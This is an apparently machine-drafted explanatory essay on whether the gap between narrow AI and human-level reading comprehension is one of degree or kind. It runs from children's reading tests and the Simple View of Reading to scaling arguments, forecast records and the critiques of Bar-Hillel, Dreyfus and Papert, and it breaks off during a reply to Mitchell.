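# Is the gap between narrow AI and human-level reading and reasoning one of degree or of kind?

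## What the question asks and what the terms mean

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how far a machine that does one task well is from one that can think and learn as broadly as a person. Some think the gap is one of degree and that more data, computing power and engineering will close it. Others think it is one of kind and expect that closing it will take something nobody has invented yet. Reading is one of the oldest test cases in this debate. A children's reading test looks easy, comes with human scores for comparison, and seems to draw on a good deal of what people know about the world.

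### A dog, some rain and two questions

*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) uses a story that goes roughly like this. One day it rains. Allie comes to the house, and Rover the dog runs out the door. He barks when he feels the rain, then runs straight back inside.

Now two questions: what does Rover do when he feels the rain, and why does he run back inside?

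A program can answer the question about what Rover does without knowing anything about dogs or weather. It counts how many different words the question shares with each sentence and picks the one that shares the most. "He barks when he feels the rain" shares five, no other sentence shares more than two, and it contains the answer. *Deep Read* (Hirschman, Light and colleagues, 1999) described a program that worked much like this, with some extra rules for names and pronouns. On stories for American third to sixth graders, it found the right sentence 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 4 or 5% for picking at random. On "why" questions it got about 20%. Word matching fails on the question of why Rover runs back inside, because the best match, "Then he runs straight back inside", repeats the question without giving a reason.

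Dunietz and colleagues spelled out what a reader has to add: Rover is outside, running to a place gets you there, rain falls on things outdoors and mostly misses things indoors, and most dogs would rather stay dry. Hardly any of this is in the story, and small children know all of it. AI researchers call it commonsense knowledge, meaning what nearly everyone knows about objects, people and events and rarely writes down.

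This is why a reading test has seemed a fair measure of general intelligence. Facts about rain and dogs also help someone plan a walk or decide where to leave a bicycle, so a machine that has them and can use them at the right moment should be able to do more than understand stories. The idea goes back at least to 1972, when Eugene Charniak proposed giving a program background knowledge so that it could answer questions about children's stories. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), in *MCTest*, built a test on the same reasoning. They paid people to write short fictional stories, each with four multiple-choice questions, using only the 8,000 or so words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. Because the stories were invented, no encyclopedia held the answers. They required at least two of the four questions to depend on more than one sentence of the story, which makes word matching harder,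 though they admitted that a clever enough analysis of the words might still succeed.

All such tests have a weakness, because people who write questions for children leave out whatever every child knows. For example, nobody asks an eight-year-old whether Rover is still in the garden at the end of the story. Dunietz and colleagues made this complaint, and added that people given no guidance tend to write questions that a reader can answer by matching words. So a high score may mean that the machine has the unstated knowledge, or that the questions didn't require it.

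### What reading researchers mean by comprehension

Education has its own account of what a reading score measures. The most widely cited theory, according to Nie, Deacon and colleagues, in *Predicting Reading Comprehension Scores of Elementary School Students*, is the Simple View of Reading, which Philip Gough and William Tunmer put forward in 1986. It fits in one line:

R = D × C

In the formula R = D × C, R is reading comprehension. D is decoding, the ability to read single words quickly and accurately. C is language comprehension, which covers everything a person needs to understand both speech and print. If each runs from 0 to 1, strength in D or C cannot make up for a total lack of the other. A child who decodes perfectly but does not know the language scores 1 × 0 = 0. Kilpatrick (2020) recounts in *The Article that Introduced the Simple View of Reading* that the formula implies three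 kinds of reading disability: trouble with decoding, with comprehension, or with both.

The formula fits young readers well. *Investigating Reading Comprehension in Adolescents with Intellectual Disabilities* cites a long-running study of Norwegian-speaking children in which the formula's two parts explained 96% of the variation in reading comprehension. For teenagers, the fit is worse and the multiplicative link weakens, so some researchers prefer to add the parts for this age group.

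Gough and Tunmer were not thinking of machines, but their formula, which multiplies decoding (D) by language comprehension (C), shows a problem with comparing a machine's reading score with a child's. A computer receives text as characters, so for most purposes its D is close to 1. A child with D = 0.6 and C = 0.9 scores 0.54. A machine with D = 1 and C = 0.54 gets the same score, even though the child understands language far better. "Reads at third-grade level" therefore means something different for a machine than for a child.

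A real test also measures only a small part of what reading researchers mean by comprehension. In *AI and Reading Comprehension*, the reading researcher Shanahan (2026) writes that comprehension includes understanding, inferring, judging, interpreting, relating and remembering. The third-grade test that Nie and colleagues studied gives children 35 minutes for 11 short texts, with three to six multiple-choice questions on each, which leaves little room to test remembering.

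### Narrow, general, degree and kind

A narrow AI is a system that does one kind of task well but cannot apply that skill to other kinds. The 1999 program, for example, could only pick a sentence out of a story. General intelligence is the ability to learn and do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. In a machine, it is called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

That is a working definition, and others differ enough to matter. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, mean a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of the prose in this report from the policy research organisation RAND, and RAND's researchers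 checked it.) They cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for machines that outdo people at every task was 2047. The median estimate for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two sound nearly the same.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a harder objection, that human cognition is not general to begin with. That may be right, but the dispute is about matching people, however specialised they turn out to be.

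The most detailed attempt to measure the gap is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and it divides that ability into ten areas that psychologists test in people, each worth ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got all ten points for reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories. The paper warns against relying on the total, because a system with 90 points and no memory would still be badly impaired. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves unclear whether doing tasks when prompted is enough to meet it.

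A scorecard like this measures the size of the gap, while "degree" and "kind" describe what would close it. The gap is one of degree if more data, computation or engineering effort on methods already in use would close it, and one of kind if no feasible amount of those would be enough and a new method or idea is needed.

Whether the gap is one of degree depends heavily on the word "practicable". Suppose a method improves a little each time its training text doubles, but would need a thousand times all the text ever written to reach the human level. The gap would be one of degree in principle, but closing it in practice would require a different method. A shortage of text is a realistic prospect. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the good public text written by people at some point between 2026 and 2032.

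### Three claims inside the word "qualitative"

People who dislike the idea that the gap is one of degree often call it "qualitative". The word can mean any of three claims, each of which can be true when the other two are false. The first is that machine performance will level off below the human level. The second is that further progress requires a new method. The third is that the machine does the task differently from a person, even where it scores as well.

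Performance could level off because funding stops. AI has been through "winters" before, and Sarma and colleagues list tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the possible causes of another. Machines would then stay below the human level even if the existing method would have reached it with another ten years of funding, and even if they were doing the task much as people do.

Word matching is a case where further progress required a new method, even though machines as a class had not reached their limit. Hirschman and colleagues saw that counting shared words would not get them through the remaining 60% of the questions. By 2020, according to Dunietz and colleagues, neural networks had begun to match or beat human scores on reading benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing systems. Whether these newer systems read the way people do is a separate question,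 and even if they do, counting shared words would still be inadequate.

A machine can also do a task differently from people. A pocket calculator multiplies by a process unlike any a schoolchild uses, yet it has not levelled off below the human level and needs no new idea to improve it. In reading, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for recognising letters and decoding words, partly because it takes in text in chunks larger than a letter, but two of the three points for reading comprehension. Under the Simple View, a child who cannot decode words cannot comprehend print at all.

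How a machine works sometimes matters even when the score is the same. For example, a language model with no lasting memory can make do if its developers feed it the whole record of earlier work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a workaround a "capability contortion" and argue that this one breaks down on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. Someone who only wants the test result can ignore how the machine got it, but anyone who wants to predict what will happen on a longer or stranger task has to take it into account.

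To keep the three apart, "gap of kind" will refer only to the claim that a new method is needed.

### How a language model learns

Most of the machines in this argument are language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with text prediction. The model receives the start of a passage, such as "He barks when he feels the", and gives a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. If that word was "rain", the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then repeats the process with more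 text.

Nobody tells the model that dogs dislike getting wet, but picking this up improves its guesses about stories like Rover's, so the penalty pushes it to do so. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes such abilities as implicit in the prediction task and says they are hard to explain partly because nobody designed them. A large part of the dispute is over whether what the model picks up counts as knowledge.

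A model trained only to predict text continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. So developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on people's judgements of which of several answers is better. Human judgement is slow, expensive and inconsistent between raters, and it is hard to tell which step of a long answer went wrong. For some tasks, developers can instead use reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem, for example, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes a very large improvement from the end of 2024 onwards to models trained heavily in this way, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

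"Scaling" a model means increasing one or more of the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run the model), and the thinking time (the amount of calculation the model uses on a single question, by reasoning at greater length or making several attempts). Compute for training the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Even fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about a million in ten years. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that describe how prediction error falls as these quantities grow.

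The meaning of "known methods" has changed over time, so the phrase needs a date. In 1999 it meant counting shared words, with help from programs that strip word endings and spot names. In 2019 it meant neural networks trained first on a large body of text and then on many example questions. In 2026 it means far larger language models that have also had reinforcement learning on checkable answers and can spend time thinking. "Known methods will never read like a child" is therefore a different prediction in each of those years. Hirschman and colleagues believed that adding sources of linguistic and world knowledge to their program would quickly bring it to primary-school level. A sceptic in 1999 could reasonably have predicted that word counting would never reach that level, but would have been wrong to predict the same of machines in general.

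### Where the three views part

There are three views on these questions. One group thinks the gap is one of degree, so a better reading score measures progress towards general intelligence, and more progress of the same kind will be enough to reach it. A second group thinks success on a narrow task is not a step towards general intelligence, because the task leaves out the hard part. A third group accepts that language models have real and broad abilities but thinks they still lack particular ones, such as lasting memory or an internal picture of how the world works. This group thinks that adding them will take new ideas. Some of the disagreement is over words, but much of it is over facts: whether high reading scores come from understanding or from shortcuts in the tests, whether abilities grow steadily with scale or arrive suddenly, how well models handle problems unlike those in their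 training, how much experience a machine needs compared with a child, and whether past progress came from more effort on known methods or from new ideas.

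## The view that the gap is one of degree

People who think the gap is one of degree cite the history of AI, the way language models improve as they grow, the anatomy of the human brain, and supposed barriers that AI has already overcome. None of these arguments settles how long it would take to close the gap. Estimates from people who think no breakthrough is missing range from a few years to several centuries.

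### The bitter lesson

In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to give programs a human understanding of the game. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls their complaint that people did not play by brute force. Twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go in a similar way, by combining search with what they had learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks with even less built-in knowledge later did better still. Computer vision developed similarly.

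Sutton, who helped to invent reinforcement learning, rests his argument on four observations:

1. AI researchers often try to build knowledge into their programs.
2. In the short term this always helps.
3. In the long run it stops helping and can even hold progress back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computation.

Computation keeps getting cheaper, so Sutton concludes that researchers should work on general methods that improve with more of it and stop trying to program in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects. On this view, nobody should write down facts like "dogs dislike rain", because the list of such facts is endless and a good enough learning method will pick them up.

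The history makes a persuasive case against hand-built knowledge, but it doesn't show that the general methods of any given year are good enough. Speech recognition used two general methods in turn, and the second beat the first. Sutton himself writes that cheap computation helped speech recognition only when "a means was found to put it to good use". Someone could accept all four observations and still think that AI needs another general method that nobody has invented, which would make the gap one of kind.

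### The scaling hypothesis

The stronger claim is that the right general method already exists. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times as large as GPT-2. The pseudonymous writer Gwern responded with an essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, explaining why predicting text might be enough to close the gap.

The essay measures the training penalty in bits per character, where one bit is the penalty for giving the right character a probability of one half. An untrained model's penalty is 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits. Gwern puts the human figure at about 0.7 bits.

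The remaining gap between a good model and a person consists of rare and difficult mistakes. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, though any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago adds far less to the loss.

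The argument therefore has three premises. The first is that text depends throughout on logic, cause and effect, and what people want. The second is that a model learns the easy patterns first, so more and more of its remaining errors are ones that only understanding would remove. The third is that the penalty keeps falling predictably with scale, as the scaling laws describe. If all three hold, enough scale will lead a model to understand what it reads.

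Gwern had long found this reasoning hard to fault but also hard to believe. The worries were that training might need more text than exists, that a model might keep absorbing surface facts without learning to reason, or that its design might cause performance to level off at a poor standard. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because its prediction error fell in line with the earlier curves, and because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. This was good evidence for one more large step up the curve, but any of the three problems could still arise further along.

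Gwern called the full claim the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger versions. Gwern attributed to DeepMind a weaker version, in which researchers must invent each part of a general intelligence before scaling it up. Under the definitions used here, the weaker version describes a gap of kind, because somebody still has to invent the parts.

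In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, Jared Kaplan, a physicist at the AI company Anthropic, takes a position close to the strong version. He told his audience that AI progress is easy, that it comes mostly from more resources, and that he saw no compelling blockers. He also made what he called an "ultra naive" comparison with the brain. If a brain has 10¹⁵ connections and each fires about once a second, it performs roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime. The largest training runs at the time of his talk already used about 10²⁵. If the comparison is roughly fair, those runs used at least a lifetime's worth of computation without producing a human-level mind, so they lacked enough of something other than raw computation. Kaplan accepted that AI systems learned perhaps a thousand times less efficiently than people, but thought this irrelevant to their impact.

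### A scaled-up primate brain

Gwern compared larger neural networks to human brains, which look much like enlarged versions of other primates' brains. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned similarly in 1962. Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI predictions, quotes Good's suggestion that a machine as intelligent as a small lizard could lead, at many times the expense, to one as intelligent as a baby, and that a small further increase would give a baby Newton. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

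Neuroscientists have since found better premises for the argument than Good had. The human brain follows the same building rules as other primate brains but has more neurons, and people can do far more than other primates. So enlarging a working design can greatly increase ability, and perhaps the same is true of machines.

The evidence for the common building rules is good. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, described the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain. It has about 86 billion neurons and, according to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the mass expected of a primate with that many. The share of those neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is also normal for a primate. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the human total at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans.

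Elephants complicate the argument. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which may reflect specialised senses and movement, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) gives 16 billion neurons for the human cortex, about 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. Counting only cortical neurons ranks humans first, but it means choosing which neurons matter after seeing which animals are clever.

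Another reply is that people owe their abilities more to language and culture than to brain size. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes an experiment in which Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world and much better on social ones. If human brains were simply more powerful, the children should have done better on both. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that the ability to share and understand intentions sets people apart and lets each generation build on the last one's discoveries. In *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, de Saint-Laurent (2015) objects that Tomasello underrates the social skills of other apes. The experiment compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten, so it doesn't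 show how much an adult human brain adds.

Size and culture may not be competing explanations. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* develops the idea that culture drove the growth of brains. Applied to machines, the cultural argument could support either side. Language models train on a large part of what human culture has written down, so if accumulated knowledge is the missing ingredient, they already have a lot of it. But if the ingredient is a child's ability to work out what another person is attending to and why, more text may not supply it. Enlarging a primate brain worked because the primate design was already good, and we can't tell from the biology whether today's neural networks are at that stage.

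### Barriers that fell

Critics have often said that bigger models would never manage a particular task, and bigger models have often gone on to manage it. If this keeps happening without anyone designing a fix for the specific weakness, models will probably gain the abilities they still lack by getting bigger too.

Mathematics is the most striking case. A post on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that models bigger than GPT-3 would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. Kaplan's slides list reasoning and mathematics among the things general AI systems did worst, although he thought that letting models write out their working would help. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI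 researchers when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

This is strong evidence against the claim that language models could never do serious mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the next barrier will fall, because people remember the barriers that fell. Kaplan's own list includes one that had not fallen, the inefficiency of machine learning compared with human learning. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* acknowledged that a long run of predictions about what AI can't do had failed almost at once, but still expected general intelligence to take decades, because milestones can mislead.

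The phrase "without a remedy" is also doubtful here, because from late 2024 developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning with checkable answers to improve reasoning. How far mathematics supports the argument depends partly on whether this was a new idea or more effort on an old one.

### Many small steps, and centuries to go

Someone can believe that no great idea is missing and still expect the work to take a very long time, as the economist Robin Hanson does. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, he argues that most innovation consists of many small improvements and that the current AI boom does not look very different from earlier ones.

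Starting in 2012, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. His own guess was 5 to 10%, and many of the answers were similar. At a constant rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the replies, including 5% from Melanie Mitchell for reasoning by analogy, less than 1% from Aaron Dollar for robotic grasping, and 20% from Claire Cardie for natural language processing in 2013. At the pace Cardie estimated, language processing would reach human level 80 years later, in about 2093.

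The result depends heavily on who is asked. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts calculated a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's group, but only 36 years for a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Among that survey's respondents with at least 20 years in their field, the median was 142 years, though there were only eight of them.

A bigger problem is that the constant rate doesn't account for growth in the computing power available to AI researchers, which rose roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's survey. So "5 to 10% every 20 years" could just as well mean "5 to 10% for every thousandfold increase in computing". Extending that growth for 372 years would multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶, far more than common estimates of what the whole of evolution used.

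*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes five years instead of 20. If progress does depend on how many times computing power multiplies, Hanson's estimate of 200 to 400 years falls to 50 to 100, and Cardie's date for language moves from 2093 to 2033. If spending stopped growing and only the hardware improved, by a factor of about 1.5 a year, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years and Hanson's estimate would be close to its original range.

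Even the corrected date for language looks too late. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing in 2025 on the scorecard that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. The date may be off partly because "share of the distance" is a poor measure of progress. Todd admits overlooking that, on a trend of steady doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A subfield that seems to have covered a twentieth of the distance may be much further along. Hanson's estimate has failed for language, but it is too early to say the same of robotic grasping. The growth in effort may also not last. Genewein and colleagues, who are mostly at Google DeepMind, think the current approach might reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

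### How the forecasts have fared

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little.

Todd had expected faster progress than most, and AI still exceeded several of his forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

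The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

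Two other checks complicate this picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. So some groups were about right over a single year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But that sample is tiny, and the ledger collects the most attention-grabbing predictions.

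Over a longer period the optimists have a worse record. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. Muehlhauser points out that the field was never as uniformly hopeful as people now remember. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought adult human-level intelligence in machines was more than 50 years away.

### Whether the curves measure the right thing

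Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes the recent successes largely to trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when they led to predictions that sounded like science fiction. This works only as long as the line measures the ability people care about.

The scaling hypothesis faces a problem even if its own assumptions are granted. If the errors that reveal a lack of understanding add only hundredths or thousandths of a bit per character, the average penalty can fall smoothly while many of them remain. Gwern asked what a further 30% drop in GPT-3's penalty would bring, and answered "I don't know". Gwern also noticed that scores on the usual language benchmarks were a poor guide to what GPT-3 could do. Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years,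 and that test questions from widely used benchmarks have turned up in training data.

Unsolved mathematics problems are the best answer to this worry, because they have no existing solutions to leak. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize stature by the end of 2027. The gap turned out to be narrow, and in mathematics, at least, rising benchmark scores did track the ability people wanted to measure.

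Evidence from work in general is harder to interpret. Kaplan thought the best argument against his own view was that if AI would soon be able to do most office work, its share of the economy should already have been much larger. Todd found no large effects on output or employment by October 2026, though he and most other forecasters had expected none so soon. Companies may be slow to change how they work. AI may also have improved fastest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and much of what people do at work may be harder to check.

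## The view that narrow success is not a step towards general intelligence

Sceptics have long objected that success on one task is weak evidence of success on others, however fast performance on that task improves. They were making this objection about machine translation by 1960, and their best-known example was a children's story.

### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Bar-Hillel (1960) described a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this pen is an enclosure for small children, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Translation researchers hoped that a program could settle such cases by looking at enough of the surrounding words, but these words don't mention the size of anything.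 Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could get it right, except by a trick that would fail on the next example.

Colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought that would take a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for ever. People infer these facts rather than storing them all, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same situations.

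Masterman (1959) was more hopeful in her reply to an early version of the argument. She proposed finding what Bar-Hillel's awkward sentences had in common and dealing with that, though she was defending only "reasonably idiomatic" translation.

Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success misleads people. In a Russian sentence of 20 words, 12 or 13 might have more than one possible English rendering, which gives tens of thousands of combinations. If a program leaves only four words unsettled, with three renderings each, it cuts the total to 3⁴ = 81. It has then eliminated more than 99% of the combinations but settled only about two thirds of the ambiguous words, and the four that remain may all be like "pen". Bar-Hillel called this a case of the "80% fallacy". The last fifth of a job can take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and some of it may be impossible. He made the same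 point about AI in general under the name "fallacy of the first step". Getting from nothing to a poor performance is usually much easier than getting from a poor performance to a good one.

Bar-Hillel was right that the methods of 1960 could not work out the meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen", but wrong that no imaginable program could. Today's language models do it easily, using knowledge they gained by predicting text, a method he did not consider. The gap between the dictionary programs of 1960 and a competent translator was one of kind, and closing it took a new method.

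### A monkey up a tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, took up Bar-Hillel's phrase. He defined the first-step fallacy as the belief that AI research has been moving slowly along a continuum towards true AI since its first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

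*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The first is the belief that narrow success is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Admirers called each of them a step towards something much bigger.

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks language encourages the mistake. When a program extracts information from a text, people say that it is "reading", and then find it natural to believe that it does something close to what a human reader does, according to a summary of her talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that a programmer tempted to call the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should call it "G0034"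 instead, and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. Mitchell applies the same idea to the names of benchmarks. A headline that computers beat people at "reading comprehension" sounds less impressive if the benchmark is called "G0034".

### What the argument proves

The reasoning that Dreyfus and Mitchell attack has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A method has improved on some task.
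2. A general intelligence would be able to do that task.
3. So the method has come closer to general intelligence, and more of the same will get there.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The method may stop improving on the task before it reaches the human level. Success so far proves only that the method can reach its present level. As long as that is below the human level, the evidence fits a limit just above the present level as well as one far beyond the human level. The method may also reach the human level on this task and be useless for any other, as happened with Deep Blue.

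Early success doesn't prove that *c* is at least *h*, but the argument gives no reason to think that *c* is below *h* either. The monkey analogy makes the argument seem stronger than it is, because everyone already knows how tall trees are and that rockets work differently, while nobody knows the corresponding limit in AI. Mitchell leaves the question open. She wrote that researchers were still debating whether larger networks and more data would bring understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing.

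Success can also be evidence without being proof. Suppose someone gives a method an even chance of reaching the human level, and thinks it has a 90% chance of passing some milestone if it will get there and a 45% chance if it will stall. If the method passes, the odds that it will reach the human level double, and the estimate should rise from 50% to 67%. The monkey's success in climbing a tree should not change the estimate, since monkeys would climb trees whether or not climbing led to the moon. When judging a particular success, it is therefore useful to ask how likely it would have been if the method were going to stall.

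### The horse with hay fever

To show that there is an obstacle, a sceptic has to name one. Dreyfus named common sense, and Mitchell agrees with him.

One of Dreyfus's examples is betting on a horse race. A program could compare the horses' past form, but there is no obvious end to the other things that could decide the race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner.

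A program betting on a horse race has to work out which facts matter, as well as cope with how many there are. Goldenrod matters if it grows near the track and is in flower that day. A quarrel matters if it has left the jockey angry enough to ride badly. A program that checks every fact against every other will never finish, and one that works through a fixed list will miss the quarrel. A person who hears about the quarrel immediately sees that it is relevant, and ignores the colour of the jockey's car. Adding more facts by hand, as the Cyc project did, gives the program more to search through without helping it pick out the relevant ones. The story about Rover in a children's reading test raises the same difficulty on a small scale, because a reader has to use the fact that rain mostly misses things indoors and ignore thousands of other facts about rain.

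Mitchell makes the same distinction between having knowledge and using it to predict and act. She adds that infants seem to start with some basic grasp of space, time, causes and other people, which no one yet knew how to give a machine. She also cites the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which companies built from rules that human experts had written down. These systems often failed in new situations because the experts had been relying on common sense that they never thought to mention.

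### Papert's reply

The mathematician and AI pioneer Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, quoted Dreyfus's horse-race example to attack it. Dreyfus had written that a machine leaving out possibly relevant factors would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert answered that the same was true of any human who was not superhumanly quick and well informed. Punters lose money because they haven't heard about the quarrel. On Papert's reading, Dreyfus used a superhuman standard to prove that machines would fail, then switched to an ordinary human one to criticise the people building them.

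Papert's other main complaint was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had put draughts (checkers) in a class of intelligent activity that a digital computer could manage, and chess in one that it could not. He wrote that a draughts program could explore all the possibilities as many as 20 moves ahead. Papert pointed out that this is absurd. A draughts position offers about seven legal moves on average, so looking 20 moves ahead means examining 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences. At a million a second, that takes some 2,500 years. Chess has about 30 legal moves per position, so the numbers grow faster, but programs for both games have to cut the search short. Dreyfus had mistaken a difference of degree for one of kind. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the feeble machines of the 1950s, without asking whether one with a million times the capacity might do better.

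Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While one of his papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus replied that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

The most useful part of Papert's essay sorts the possible barriers to machine intelligence into four types:

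- **Turing barriers** are things that no finite machine can ever do.
- **Theory barriers** come from what researchers don't yet know.
- **Economic barriers** are a lack of money, and so of programming time and computer memory.
- **People barriers** are a shortage of talented people to do the work.

A theory barrier makes the gap one of kind, while economic and people barriers make it one of degree. Papert accused Dreyfus of seeing a Turing barrier where there was none. Papert thought that intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge and operations on it, so an intelligent machine would have to be very large, and the main constraints would be money and people.

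Papert was right about chess and about size. But the hand-written knowledge that most AI researchers then favoured did not scale up as he hoped, and two AI winters followed. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described AI as two rival schools, one using logic to manipulate symbols and the other using statistics to imitate a brain that learns. The first school ran into trouble over common sense, and language models descend from the second. Dreyfus's diagnosis of what was wrong with the AI of the 1960s has lasted much better than his claim that digital computers could not produce intelligent behaviour, since language models run on digital computers.

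### Whether GPT-3 was a step

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Mitchell in 2021. He agreed that people underestimate the distance between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could learn tasks from examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. For example, if the prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model supplies the French without any change to its parameters.

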